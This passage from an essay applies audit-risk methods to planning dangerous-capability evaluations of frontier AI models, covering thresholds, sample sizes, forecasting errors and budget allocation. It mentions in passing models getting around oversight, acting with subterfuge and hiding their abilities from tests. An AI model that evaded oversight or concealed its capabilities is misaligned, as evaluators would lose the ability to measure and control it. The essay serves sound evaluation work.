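| Anthropic | Replacing all its AI researchers, or doubling AI progress | Yes, though it is hard to measure |
| Google DeepMind | Doing all the work of any AI research team at Google | Yes |
| Anthropic | CB-2: replacing scarce experts on new weapons | Partly, as no test result marks the line |
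| OpenAI | High in self-improvement: an engineer's help for every researcher | Partly, for the same reason |
| Anthropic | CB-1: "significantly" helping people make known weapons | Partly, as the amount of help is unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons and cyberattack: "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No, too vague |
| EU Code | Tiers that each developer defines | Depends on the developer |

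The lists also cover different capabilities. Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. A large gap in a model's measured persuasiveness could therefore change DeepMind's safeguards without triggering anything in OpenAI's framework, although OpenAI would still have to consider it under the EU Code. An outside evaluator who tests both companies' models needs to ask which decision the results will inform.

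Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and new weapons. Auditors face the same problem when a company's circumstances change during an audit. If the PCAOB's rules lead them to a lower materiality level, they have to reconsider their risk assessments and adjust their tests, because work that was sufficient for the old level may not be thorough enough for the new one.

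### Anthropic's biology judgements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Once a developer treats a model as having reached a threshold and applies the safeguards, it gains little from measuring that capability more precisely, because more tests could at most show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Testing is more useful for measuring how far the model is below CB-2.

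Anthropic's models have seemed close to CB-2 for some time. When it released Claude Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the later Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In some of the evidence, quoted by Mowshowitz, people used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in one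 and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. It was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. This matters for planning as well as for accountability. A feasibility score of 3 would leave plenty of room for error if the threshold were 8, but if it were 4, slightly better prompts might be enough to close the gap. An evaluator who doesn't know the threshold cannot work out a tolerable gap or how much testing is enough.

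The consequences of crossing CB-2 also depend on the version of the model. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 but still released it with expanded biology safeguards, similar to those it planned for models above the threshold. Missing a CB-2 capability in Opus 5.5 would therefore probably matter less than the word "threshold" suggests. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards, while approved biomedical organisations can use Mythos, so missing the same capability could be more serious in Mythos.

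### Why close scores need more testing

Suppose an evaluator places a threshold at a 50% success rate on a set of tasks (all the figures in this example are invented). If a model scores 20%, the result could be 30 points too low without hiding a crossing. At 45%, there are only 5 points to spare. The evaluator wants enough tasks that a model whose true success rate is 50% would have at most about a 5% chance of scoring that low by luck. If *g* is the tolerable gap as a fraction, the required number of independent tasks is roughly

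*n* = 0.68 / *g*².

| Measured score | Tolerable gap | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 points | about 8 |
| 30% | 20 points | about 17 |
| 40% | 10 points | about 68 |
| 45% | 5 points | about 270 |
| 48% | 2 points | about 1,700 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks, so a capability just below its threshold can use up a large part of the budget.

The calculation allows only for sampling error. If the evaluator thinks that better elicitation could add 10 points to the score, they must subtract those points from the tolerable gap. A model that scores 30% then has 10 points left for sampling error, and needs about 68 tasks instead of 17. A model that scores 45% has no room left for sampling error, so adding tasks won't help. The evaluator then has to improve the elicitation or treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

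Extra testing is especially expensive for CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's judgement depended mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming with people, where it lacked strategic judgement and gave poorly calibrated advice. Automated tests can supply hundreds of results cheaply, but an exercise with specialists may supply only 16. If each of those were an independent pass or fail, the observed success rate would have to be about 20 points below 50% to rule out a true rate of 50%.

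A developer can also act before it has resolved doubts about a model's capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion.

### Where money and harm differ

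Applying tolerable misstatement to AI evaluation has a serious weakness, because errors in measuring different capabilities don't share a unit. An auditor can add up errors in different accounts because they are all amounts of money, then compare the total with overall materiality. But if an evaluator underestimates a model by 10 points in virology and 10 points in persuasion, adding the two errors doesn't give a meaningful total.

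Expected harm could serve as a common unit, as it does in the allocation problem, but harm from AI is likely to be heavy-tailed, with a few extreme events accounting for most of the total. Suppose that one missed capability is certain to cause $1 million of fraud, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 million in both cases. But if the true chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, its expected harm is $10 million, and no evaluator can reliably tell such small probabilities apart. The total would therefore depend mostly on the least certain estimate. An auditor who checks for overstated inventory at least knows the maximum error, because the overstatement can't exceed the amount in the company's books.

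Capabilities that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. If an attack has four independent steps and the model completes each one 60% of the time in testing, its estimated chance of completing the whole attack is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If its true success rate is 80% on one step, that chance rises only to 17%, which may not change any decision. But if its true rate is 80% on all four steps, the chance rises to 41%. That increase of 28 percentage points is well over four times the increase from underestimating a single step. The underestimates are also likely to occur together, since a poor scaffold or weak prompts can lower the scores on every step.

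Some abilities contribute to nearly every dangerous task. Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction, and would put highly autonomous systems under tighter access rules even when their other capabilities did not require it. Google DeepMind assesses "cross-cutting" capabilities, including tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. Some thresholds already combine several conditions. A model reaches one of DeepMind's tracked levels when it can understand its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that are heavily relied on, have access to sensitive assets, and have some capacity for independent action and subterfuge.

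A defender of the analogy can reply that auditors also look beyond the amount of money involved. They treat a small illegal payment as material because of what it could lead to, just as an evaluator might worry about a modest hacking ability in a highly autonomous model. The PCAOB also tells auditors not to assume that an error is isolated. Likewise, if a test has missed an ability because of bad prompts, the evaluator should check other tests that used the same prompts.

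This reply works well for judging a problem already found, but less well for deciding where to look. The PCAOB expects auditors to stay alert to errors that are material only because of their nature, yet concedes that designing tests to find them is usually impractical. AI evaluators can't accept that limit, because most of the harms they worry about are material by nature, and adding up scores will not reveal them. They have to start from specific scenarios, as DeepMind does, and ask which abilities each one requires. They can then test a whole scenario, as AISI does with its simulated network attack, to measure the combined effect of those abilities directly. Such tests are expensive and each covers only one route to harm, so evaluators still need to test the shared abilities separately, including ones like tool use and long-term planning that may have no threshold of their own.

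## How can the risk of each capability be judged before testing?

An evaluator who plans with the audit risk model has to estimate inherent risk and control risk before running any tests. Both depend on which opinion the evaluator wants to give, for example that the model lacks a certain capability, or that a particular deployment is safe enough given its filters, access limits and monitoring. These two opinions involve different controls, and an evaluator who confuses them can end up testing far too little.

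### Two kinds of opinion

A developer might claim that its model can't break into a company's network without human help. For an opinion on capability, this claim is the equivalent of the accounts. Inherent risk is the chance that the model can do it, leaving the developer's tests aside. The developer's own evaluations are the control, since they should find the ability and prevent a false claim. Control risk is the chance that they miss it.

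An opinion on deployment assesses the claim that releasing the model in a certain form won't lead to serious attacks. Inherent risk is the chance of such attacks if the developer released the model without safeguards. It depends on what the model can do and who would want to misuse it. The safeguards are the controls, and control risk is the chance that they fail to stop an attacker.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.2 versions. Fable is public, while Mythos has looser cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. Because the model is the same, an opinion on what it can do has to be the same for both forms, though an opinion on whether the deployment is safe can differ.

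Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that such a model can break into a network at 60%, and the chance that the developer's tests would miss this at 50% (these figures are invented). To keep audit risk at 3%, detection risk can be at most 0.03 / (0.6 × 0.5), or 10%. If the evaluator instead counts the public version's filter as the control, because it stops 90% of attack requests, control risk falls to 10%, the allowed detection risk rises to 50%, and the evaluator does much less testing. But the filter doesn't change what the model can do, so control risk is still 50%, and the real risk of wrongly clearing the model is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, five times the target. Vetted customers, or anyone who stole the model's weights, could then have an ability that the evaluator had ruled out.

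The reverse mistake is to count the developer's evaluations as a control when judging a deployment, even though a test can't block an attack. If a test finds the capability, inherent risk goes up, and only a safeguard can bring the overall risk back down.

An evaluator can also count the same safeguard twice, by rating inherent risk as low because the model refuses most hacking requests and then lowering control risk because of the same refusals. PCAOB's *AS 2110*, the US standard on assessing risk before an audit, guards against this by having auditors decide which accounts are significant "without regard to the effect of controls". An AI evaluator can do the same by estimating inherent risk for a version of the model without refusals or filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) takes this approach when it warns that, without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's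 cyber capabilities to cause serious damage.

### Evidence about inherent risk

Auditors look at how complex an account is, how prone it is to error or fraud, and what has changed since the last audit, and then ask what could go wrong. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks developers for similar background research. They must gather information that doesn't come from testing the model, such as past incidents, expert interviews, the capabilities of rival models, and forecasts of computing power and algorithms. They must then use it to design their tests.

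The most obvious evidence is how the previous model scored and how quickly scores have been rising. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of extending such trends. They fitted each method to the older models in a set of 38 language models and predicted the scores of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict its general ability, as measured by other benchmarks, and converted that into a score on the target benchmark. For leading models, its typical error was about 8 percentage points. Using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, instead of the other benchmarks raised the error to almost 10 points. Predicting a score directly from release date or training compute gave an error of about 12 points.

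Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and finds that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It cautions that improvement could slow if computing grows more slowly. It also notes that the trend may already have changed, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering.

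Training compute is harder for outsiders to use because developers often keep it secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 AI systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all the sampled closed models from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a score on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Costa also found that when METR revised this test, the gaps between models grew by about a fifth on a logarithmic scale. An evaluator who combines old and new scores in one trend could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

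Developers know how much compute they used for training and what they trained on. If a developer has added thousands of exercises in exploiting software flaws, it should expect more hacking ability than the trend suggests. An outside evaluator has to ask the developer for this information.

Scores on related benchmarks help too, but evaluators have to choose the right ones. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested whether a single index of general ability or several separate factors better predicted scores on economic benchmarks left out of the analysis. The separate factors did better under the statistical models that fitted best, but the single index did better under another type of model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using different predictors for each danger. Scores on graduate biology exams and a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions might predict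 how much the model helps with biological weapons, while coding and exploit-writing scores might predict how much it helps with cyberattacks. Evaluators would fit these predictors to past human trials, then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted help passed a set level.

Such predictors can fail when a new type of model appears. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a way to estimate ability by comparing pairs of transcripts from tests that models already find easy. The method worked for models much more capable than any used to calibrate it, but it underestimated the mathematical ability of early-2025 reasoning models.

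New tools can matter as much as a new model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, but 62% with the best public one. An evaluator who starts from last year's score therefore has to check whether better scaffolds have appeared since. The EU code calls for developers to run lighter tests at trigger points, which can include further training, a new tool or more computing power.

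Finally, evaluators can ask forecasters to estimate the risk. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the European Commission has discussed requiring developers to estimate when their future systems will pass the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. Forecasts have also become much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. In a tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but not by a statistically significant margin. However, evaluators often need answers to conditional questions, which Alexander lists as an unsolved challenge. For example, they might want to know how likely a model is to complete a network attack if its developer gives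 it a browser and ten times the computing budget.

### How well has this evidence predicted dangerous capabilities?

The clearest record of forecasting accuracy is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents with the best scores at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Actual score |
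|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |

The largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark most directly related to a dangerous capability. A forecast made by trend-fitting was also much too low. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a Cybench score for January 2026 of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available. The second figure was 16 points too low, although the same method had a typical error of under 10 points on past data. They had warned that their forecast might be too low because it ignored the gains from letting models use more computing power while answering.

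Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, which then ran from low to critical. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill, but they give an evaluator little reason to trust a 30% forecast for weapons.

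Epoch AI looked for explanations in the forecasters' stated reasons. Some forecasters did not extend existing trends on Cybench, and many thought developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores that might bring more scrutiny. On weapons, many argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats. They did not expect models to give people with only basic training meaningful help, which was enough to reach the higher level.

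Other forecasts were wrong too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. They scored 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-produced solution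 to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

These misses are less independent than they look. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many forecasters seem to have made the same wrong guess. Most of the questions also concerned general ability rather than dangerous capabilities. And some forecasts held up or were too high, as with SWE-bench Verified and the common view that AI would not yet affect employment much. So evaluators can't assume that every future forecast will be 20 points too low.

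Evaluators still have to decide how much to adjust a forecast for past forecasting errors, and this choice can matter more than all the other evidence. Suppose a trend predicts that a model will score 45% on a hacking test, where the threshold is 60%, and that forecast errors typically spread about 10 points either way (the score and threshold are invented). If the errors are as likely to be high as low, the model has about a 7% chance of crossing the threshold. If forecasts tend to be 20 points too low, as the survey's was for Cybench, the chance is about 69%. The EU code requires the safety margin around a risk tier to reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. Since a missed capability is usually worse than a false alarm, it seems reasonable to lean towards the higher figure until a light test provides better evidence.

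### When do controls deserve credit?

Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors can consider a control when they assess the likelihood of an error only if they have selected that control for testing. They must also distinguish between a control's design and its use. A rule that two managers must approve every large payment may be well designed, but if the managers share a password, one of them can approve a payment alone.

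In the network example, an evaluator who doesn't check the developer's tests has to set control risk at 100%, which lowers the allowed detection risk from 10% to 5%. The evaluator can compare the cost of checking those tests with the cost of the extra testing needed to reach 5%.

To check the developer's tests, the evaluator would ask whether the tasks cover the right skills, whether the developer used a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and whether staff tested the model the company plans to release or only an earlier version. The evaluator also needs to know how often the tests find an ability the model has. One way to find out is to have the developer train several models with known hacking skills and see whether its testing team can detect those skills without being told which models have them. If the team finds 14 out of 20, control risk is roughly 30%. Real abilities may be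 harder to bring out than planted ones, so the true figure could be higher.

The evaluator usually already knows the result of the developer's tests, so Bayes' rule gives the right estimate of the remaining risk. If there was a 60% chance that the model had the capability, and the tests would miss it half the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 43%. Multiplying the two risks would give 30%, which is too low.

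For a deployment opinion, the evaluator has to attack the safeguards, since published figures don't always measure how well they work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This measures how rarely they interrupt users, but not what share of attacks they stop.

An outside evaluator may not have time to test all of this, and an internal audit team could do some of the work. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers who run those controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 proposal by Jonas Schuett and divides the work into three levels. Model-level audits check whether the evaluations reflect what the model really does and whether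 its filters work under attack. System-level audits cover access controls, monitoring, the security of the weights and the response to incidents. Governance-level audits cover who can approve a release and how staff can raise concerns.

For an opinion on capability, the evaluator mainly needs the part of the model-level audit that covers evaluations. For an opinion on deployment, the evaluator also needs the system-level audit, because filters offer no protection if someone steals the weights. Governance affects both. The PCAOB tells auditors to always consider the risk that managers will override controls. An AI company's leaders might likewise shorten a test to meet a launch date or turn off a filter for an important customer.

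Gomez and colleagues expect model-level findings to go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and prompting methods keep appearing. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover only one release in three. They suggest auditing different levels at different intervals and hiring outside specialists to work under an internal head of audit. Schuett had warned that audits could clash with release schedules, that few people have the right expertise, and that auditors would find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. An outside evaluator should therefore repeat some of the internal auditors' tests before relying on the rest. This approach is still mostly a proposal. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI companies covers the company's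 controls as a whole, beyond specific technical claims.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 60% is a guess, and that putting it into a formula makes it look like a measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its safety practices often don't fit established risk management methods. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions about risk categories as ultimately "a function of vibes", even though the company first gathers a lot of data. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic's August risk report also lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its analysis.

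One option is to rate the risk in words instead of numbers. The EU code accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical", and Anthropic writes that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Words avoid false precision, but the rating is still a guess, and two readers who agree on it could plan very different tests. Suppose "unlikely" means 5% to one reader and 30% to another. With an audit risk of 3% and no credit for controls, the first would accept a detection risk of 60% and the second only 10%.

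Ranges show the uncertainty more openly, and the EU code also accepts them. They also let the evaluator check whether the uncertainty affects the plan. The example below uses invented ranges and assumes an acceptable audit risk of 3%.

| Capability | Inherent risk | Control risk | Combined | Allowed detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 50–80% | 40–60% | 20–48% | 6–15% |
| Making a known pathogen | 10–60% | 50–80% | 5–48% | 6–60% |
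| Running a company alone | 2–6% | 50–100% | 1–6% | 50% or more |

Network attacks need thorough testing at either end of the range, so the evaluator doesn't need to settle whether inherent risk is 60% or 70%. Running a company needs at most a light test. Only the pathogen estimate affects the plan, because testing could be light or heavy depending on which end of the range is right. The evaluator should therefore start by looking for cheap evidence about pathogen risk, such as scores on a biology question set or results from planted-skill checks on the developer's tests.

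This check only works if the ranges are wide enough. Todd scored five formal forecasts from the August 2025 survey, and in two of them progress was faster than the stated range allowed. An evaluator whose ranges are also too low could rate every capability as safe to test lightly and never notice the problem. Writing down each estimate before testing and comparing it with the result afterwards can help. Over several models, the evaluator can see whether the capabilities rated at 30% turn up about 30% of the time, and correct the next set of estimates if they don't.

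## How do these risk estimates become a division of the budget?

Suppose an evaluator has $400,000 to test a new model for four capabilities: cyberattack, help with biological weapons, automated AI research and persuasion. All the figures in this example are invented.

For each capability, *p* is the chance that the model has it at a material level and the developer's own tests have not caught it. The evaluator would estimate *p* from the kinds of evidence described in the previous section. The harm weight, *w*, measures how bad it would be to miss the capability, on a scale where only the ratios matter. Spending, *x*, is in thousands of dollars, and *k* measures how quickly detection risk falls as spending rises. Detection risk is exp(−*kx*), so it is 100% when nothing is spent, and it halves with every $35,000 if *k* is 0.02 or every $69,000 if *k* is 0.01.

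| Capability | *p* | *w* | *k* | Expected loss with no testing (*w* × *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.6 | 5 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Biology | 0.3 | 10 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| AI research | 0.4 | 8 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The exponential curve assumes that each extra test has the same chance of finding a capability that all the earlier tests missed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, derive a similar curve, in which the chance of never noticing that a model has crossed a threshold falls exponentially as tests become more sensitive. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost or hidden objects, has also long used the exponential curve. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for others. The curve is optimistic for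 AI tests because it implies that enough spending can reduce detection risk to almost nothing, which may not be true when a model hides its abilities.

### Three ways to divide the money

The expected loss is the sum of *w* × *p* × exp(−*kx*) over the four capabilities. With no testing, it is 9.6. The table shows what would be spent on each capability under three rules, in thousands of dollars, with the remaining detection risk in brackets.

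| Rule | Cyberattack | Biology | AI research | Persuasion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 100 (14%) | 100 (37%) | 100 (37%) | 100 (14%) | 2.74 |
| Equal audit risk | 94 (15%) | 119 (30%) | 148 (23%) | 39 (46%) | 2.28 |
| Least expected loss | 105 (12%) | 142 (24%) | 148 (23%) | 5 (91%) | 2.18 |

The equal split tests persuasion as thoroughly as cyberattack, although persuasion accounts for only 0.4 of the original 9.6. Under the second rule, which follows the audit risk model, the evaluator spends until the audit risk (*p* times the detection risk) is about 9% for every capability. The third rule minimizes the total loss. An evaluator who split the money equally would need about $479,000 to get the loss that low.

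Most of that gain comes from abandoning the equal split. The audit risk rule achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement, and the two unequal plans differ mainly in how much money they allocate to persuasion.

### Where the next dollar averts most harm

The third rule comes from asking what the next dollar would achieve. If the evaluator spends slightly more on a capability, its expected loss falls at the rate

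*k* × *w* × *p* × exp(−*kx*).

Under the equal split, another $1,000 would avert 0.0118 units of harm in AI research but only 0.0011 in persuasion. Moving $1,000 from persuasion to AI research therefore lowers the total loss by about 0.011. Each such move makes the next one less worthwhile, because returns fall in AI research and rise in persuasion. The evaluator can keep improving the plan in this way until the rate is the same for every capability that receives money. If λ is that common rate, then

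*x* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kwp*/λ),

and a capability gets nothing if *kwp*, the value of its first dollar, is below λ. The evaluator then picks the λ at which the spending adds up to the budget. Here λ is about 0.0073 per $1,000.

We can reach the same result by imagining that we spend the money a little at a time. The first $31,000 goes to cyberattack, where tests are cheap and *p* is high. AI research then starts to get a share, and biology joins once total spending reaches $41,000. Persuasion gets nothing until spending on the other three reaches about $372,000.

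US Navy researchers began working on this problem during the Second World War, when they had to decide where to look for submarines. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) calls the quantity that searchers equalise a "rate of return" on effort, and notes that the US Coast Guard's planning software is based on the same theory. Where a searcher uses the probability that the object is in each area, an evaluator uses *w* × *p*, because some capabilities matter more than others and a model can have several at once.

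The rule assumes that returns diminish from the first dollar, but tests often have set-up costs. An evaluator who has to hire virologists or write new tasks learns nothing from the first few thousand dollars, so they have to compare whole test packages. Persuasion's $5,000 might pay for running an existing question set but not for writing one. If no question set exists, the evaluator can give persuasion nothing and divide its money among the others, which raises the expected loss only from 2.183 to 2.185. Either way, persuasion is practically untested, with a detection risk of at least 91%.

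The money for each capability also has to cover tests of different difficulty. When Bova and colleagues simulated thinner testing just above a danger threshold, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose from just under 10% to 40% in one scenario. When nearly all the tests were well above the threshold, evaluators lost track of how capable models were becoming and could be caught by surprise. Bova and colleagues recommend a balance between tests for the most severe dangers and tests close to what models can do now. In the example, the $105,000 for cyberattack should therefore not all go to one very hard simulated attack.

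### How harm and cost enter the audit risk model

The audit risk formula contains only probabilities, so an evaluator who aims for 9% audit risk for every capability treats a missed ability to persuade as seriously as a missed ability to help build a pathogen. The cost of testing affects how much the evaluator must spend to reach 9%, but not whether 9% is a sensible target.

Auditors bring in harm and cost when they choose the inputs. They can set a lower materiality level for a sensitive account, and the PCAOB's sampling standard has them weigh cost and harm when they decide how much audit risk to allow. An evaluator who does this systematically can get the third rule out of the audit formula. The acceptable audit risk for each capability has to be

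λ / (*k* × *w*),

which gives 7.3% for cyberattack and biology, 9.1% for AI research and 18.2% for persuasion. The target is stricter where a miss would do more harm and where testing is cheap. Materiality can also work through *p*. If only an extraordinary ability to persuade would change the release decision, the evaluator can set the threshold there, and the chance that the model exceeds it may be much lower than 20%.

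When auditors examine a group of companies, they have to set a materiality level for each component, such as a subsidiary. Stewart and Kinney (2013), in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, point out that auditing standards do not specify how to do this, and that practice varies. One method, described in the Journal of Accountancy, multiplies the group's overall materiality by a number that depends on how many components it has. For five components the multiple is 2.5, so a group with an overall materiality of $5 million has up to $12.5 million to divide among them. This total can exceed the group's overall materiality because the components are unlikely to all be wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. AI evaluators should be wary of a similar allowance, because one bad scaffold can lower a model's scores on every capability at once.

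In an interview with the Journal of Accountancy, the researcher Christensen described a comparison of auditors who assessed a group as a whole with auditors who assessed each component separately. Both planned the same total effort, but those who assessed components separately put more of it into the components that were risky for reasons other than size. This gives AI evaluators a reason to write down *p*, *w* and *k* for each capability before discussing the total.

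### How much do the guesses matter?

The evaluator has guessed all twelve inputs. The next table shows what the expected loss would have been under the same three spending plans if one of those guesses had been wrong. The last column shows the lowest expected loss that an evaluator with the correct input could have achieved.

| What is really true | Equal split | Equal audit risk | Least expected loss | Best possible |
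|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original guesses | 2.74 | 2.28 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| *p* for biology is 0.6, not 0.3 | 3.84 | 3.20 | 2.91 | 2.76 |
| *k* for AI research is 0.005, not 0.01 | 3.50 | 3.08 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| *w* for persuasion is 10, not 2 | 2.96 | 3.01 | 3.64 | 2.85 |

The second and third cases show that an evaluator can divide the budget reasonably well and still be badly wrong about how much risk remains. If biology is twice as likely as the evaluator thought, the expected loss is a third higher than planned, but knowing this in advance would have reduced the loss by only 5%. If AI research tests work half as well as expected, the loss is also much higher than planned, but the best plan would spend only slightly more on AI research, $153,000 instead of $148,000.

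The error over persuasion is far more damaging because the third plan, which was supposedly optimal, left persuasion almost untested. It becomes the worst of the three. An error smaller than a factor of five is enough to change the ranking. The equal audit risk plan beats the third plan once the true weight for persuasion is above about 3.1, and the equal split beats it above about 5.6. An evaluator who can't defend a weight of 2 against a weight of 4 has good reason to move some money back to persuasion. A later section shows how to divide the same budget to limit the worst case.

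Search theorists have found the same weakness. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) proves that a plan that is optimal for the searcher's beliefs can have a lower true chance of success than another plan at every moment of the search. Suppose two areas are equally easy to search, and the searcher is 80% sure that the object is in the first. The optimal plan for those beliefs starts entirely in the first area, so if the object is in the second, the searcher has no chance of finding it until the plan gets there. The gap between the believed and the true chance of detection disappears if the search goes on long enough, but AI evaluators rarely have that much time.

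When experts disagree about where the object is, the usual method is to combine their probabilities and make one plan. Hong also shows that making a separate plan from each expert's probabilities and then combining the plans can give a higher true chance of detection. If one adviser puts the risk from persuasion at 5% and another at 50%, an evaluator could try both methods and see how much the spending differs.

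### Testing in stages

The plans so far commit all the money before any results arrive. An evaluator can usually do better by screening every capability cheaply and using the results to decide where to test in depth.

A screen is worth buying if it is likely enough to change what the evaluator does next. *The Last Expectation* (2026) defines the value of information as the expected reduction in a decision's loss from learning something first. In the example, suppose a quick persuasion screen shows warning signs in 60% of models with the capability and 10% of models without it. By Bayes' rule, warning signs would raise *p* from 20% to 60%, and the evaluator would then spend about $50,000 on persuasion instead of $5,000. A clean screen would lower *p* to 10%, and the evaluator would spend nothing more on persuasion. If the screen costs $5,000, it reduces the expected loss for the whole budget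 from 2.18 to 2.15. If it costs $10,000, the expected loss rises to 2.19, because spending the money on the other capabilities would reduce the loss more. The break-even price is about $9,000.

Even a perfect persuasion test, which always revealed whether the model had the capability, would be worth only about $50,000 here. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies considering AI projects, also uses the value of perfect information as an upper bound on what a test is worth. It recommends against a pilot that costs more than the expected value of its information, unless someone states an independent reason for running it. An evaluator could have such a reason for running a $10,000 persuasion screen, such as doubt about the weight of 2.

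The second stage is also when the evaluator should spend any reserve. If the evaluator holds back $60,000, the marginal rule divides the first $340,000 between cyberattack ($94,000), biology ($120,000) and AI research ($126,000). If the evaluator had fixed the whole plan in advance, the reserve would then add $11,000 to cyberattack, $22,000 each to biology and AI research, and $5,000 to persuasion. But if all the first-stage tests find no dangerous capabilities, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 18% for cyberattack, 11% for biology and 16% for AI research, with persuasion still at 20%. With these probabilities, the best division of the reserve is $29,000 for cyberattack, $10,000 for biology, $21,000 for AI research and nothing for persuasion. The evaluator had most expected to find cyber capabilities, so finding none leaves more doubt there than in biology or AI research.

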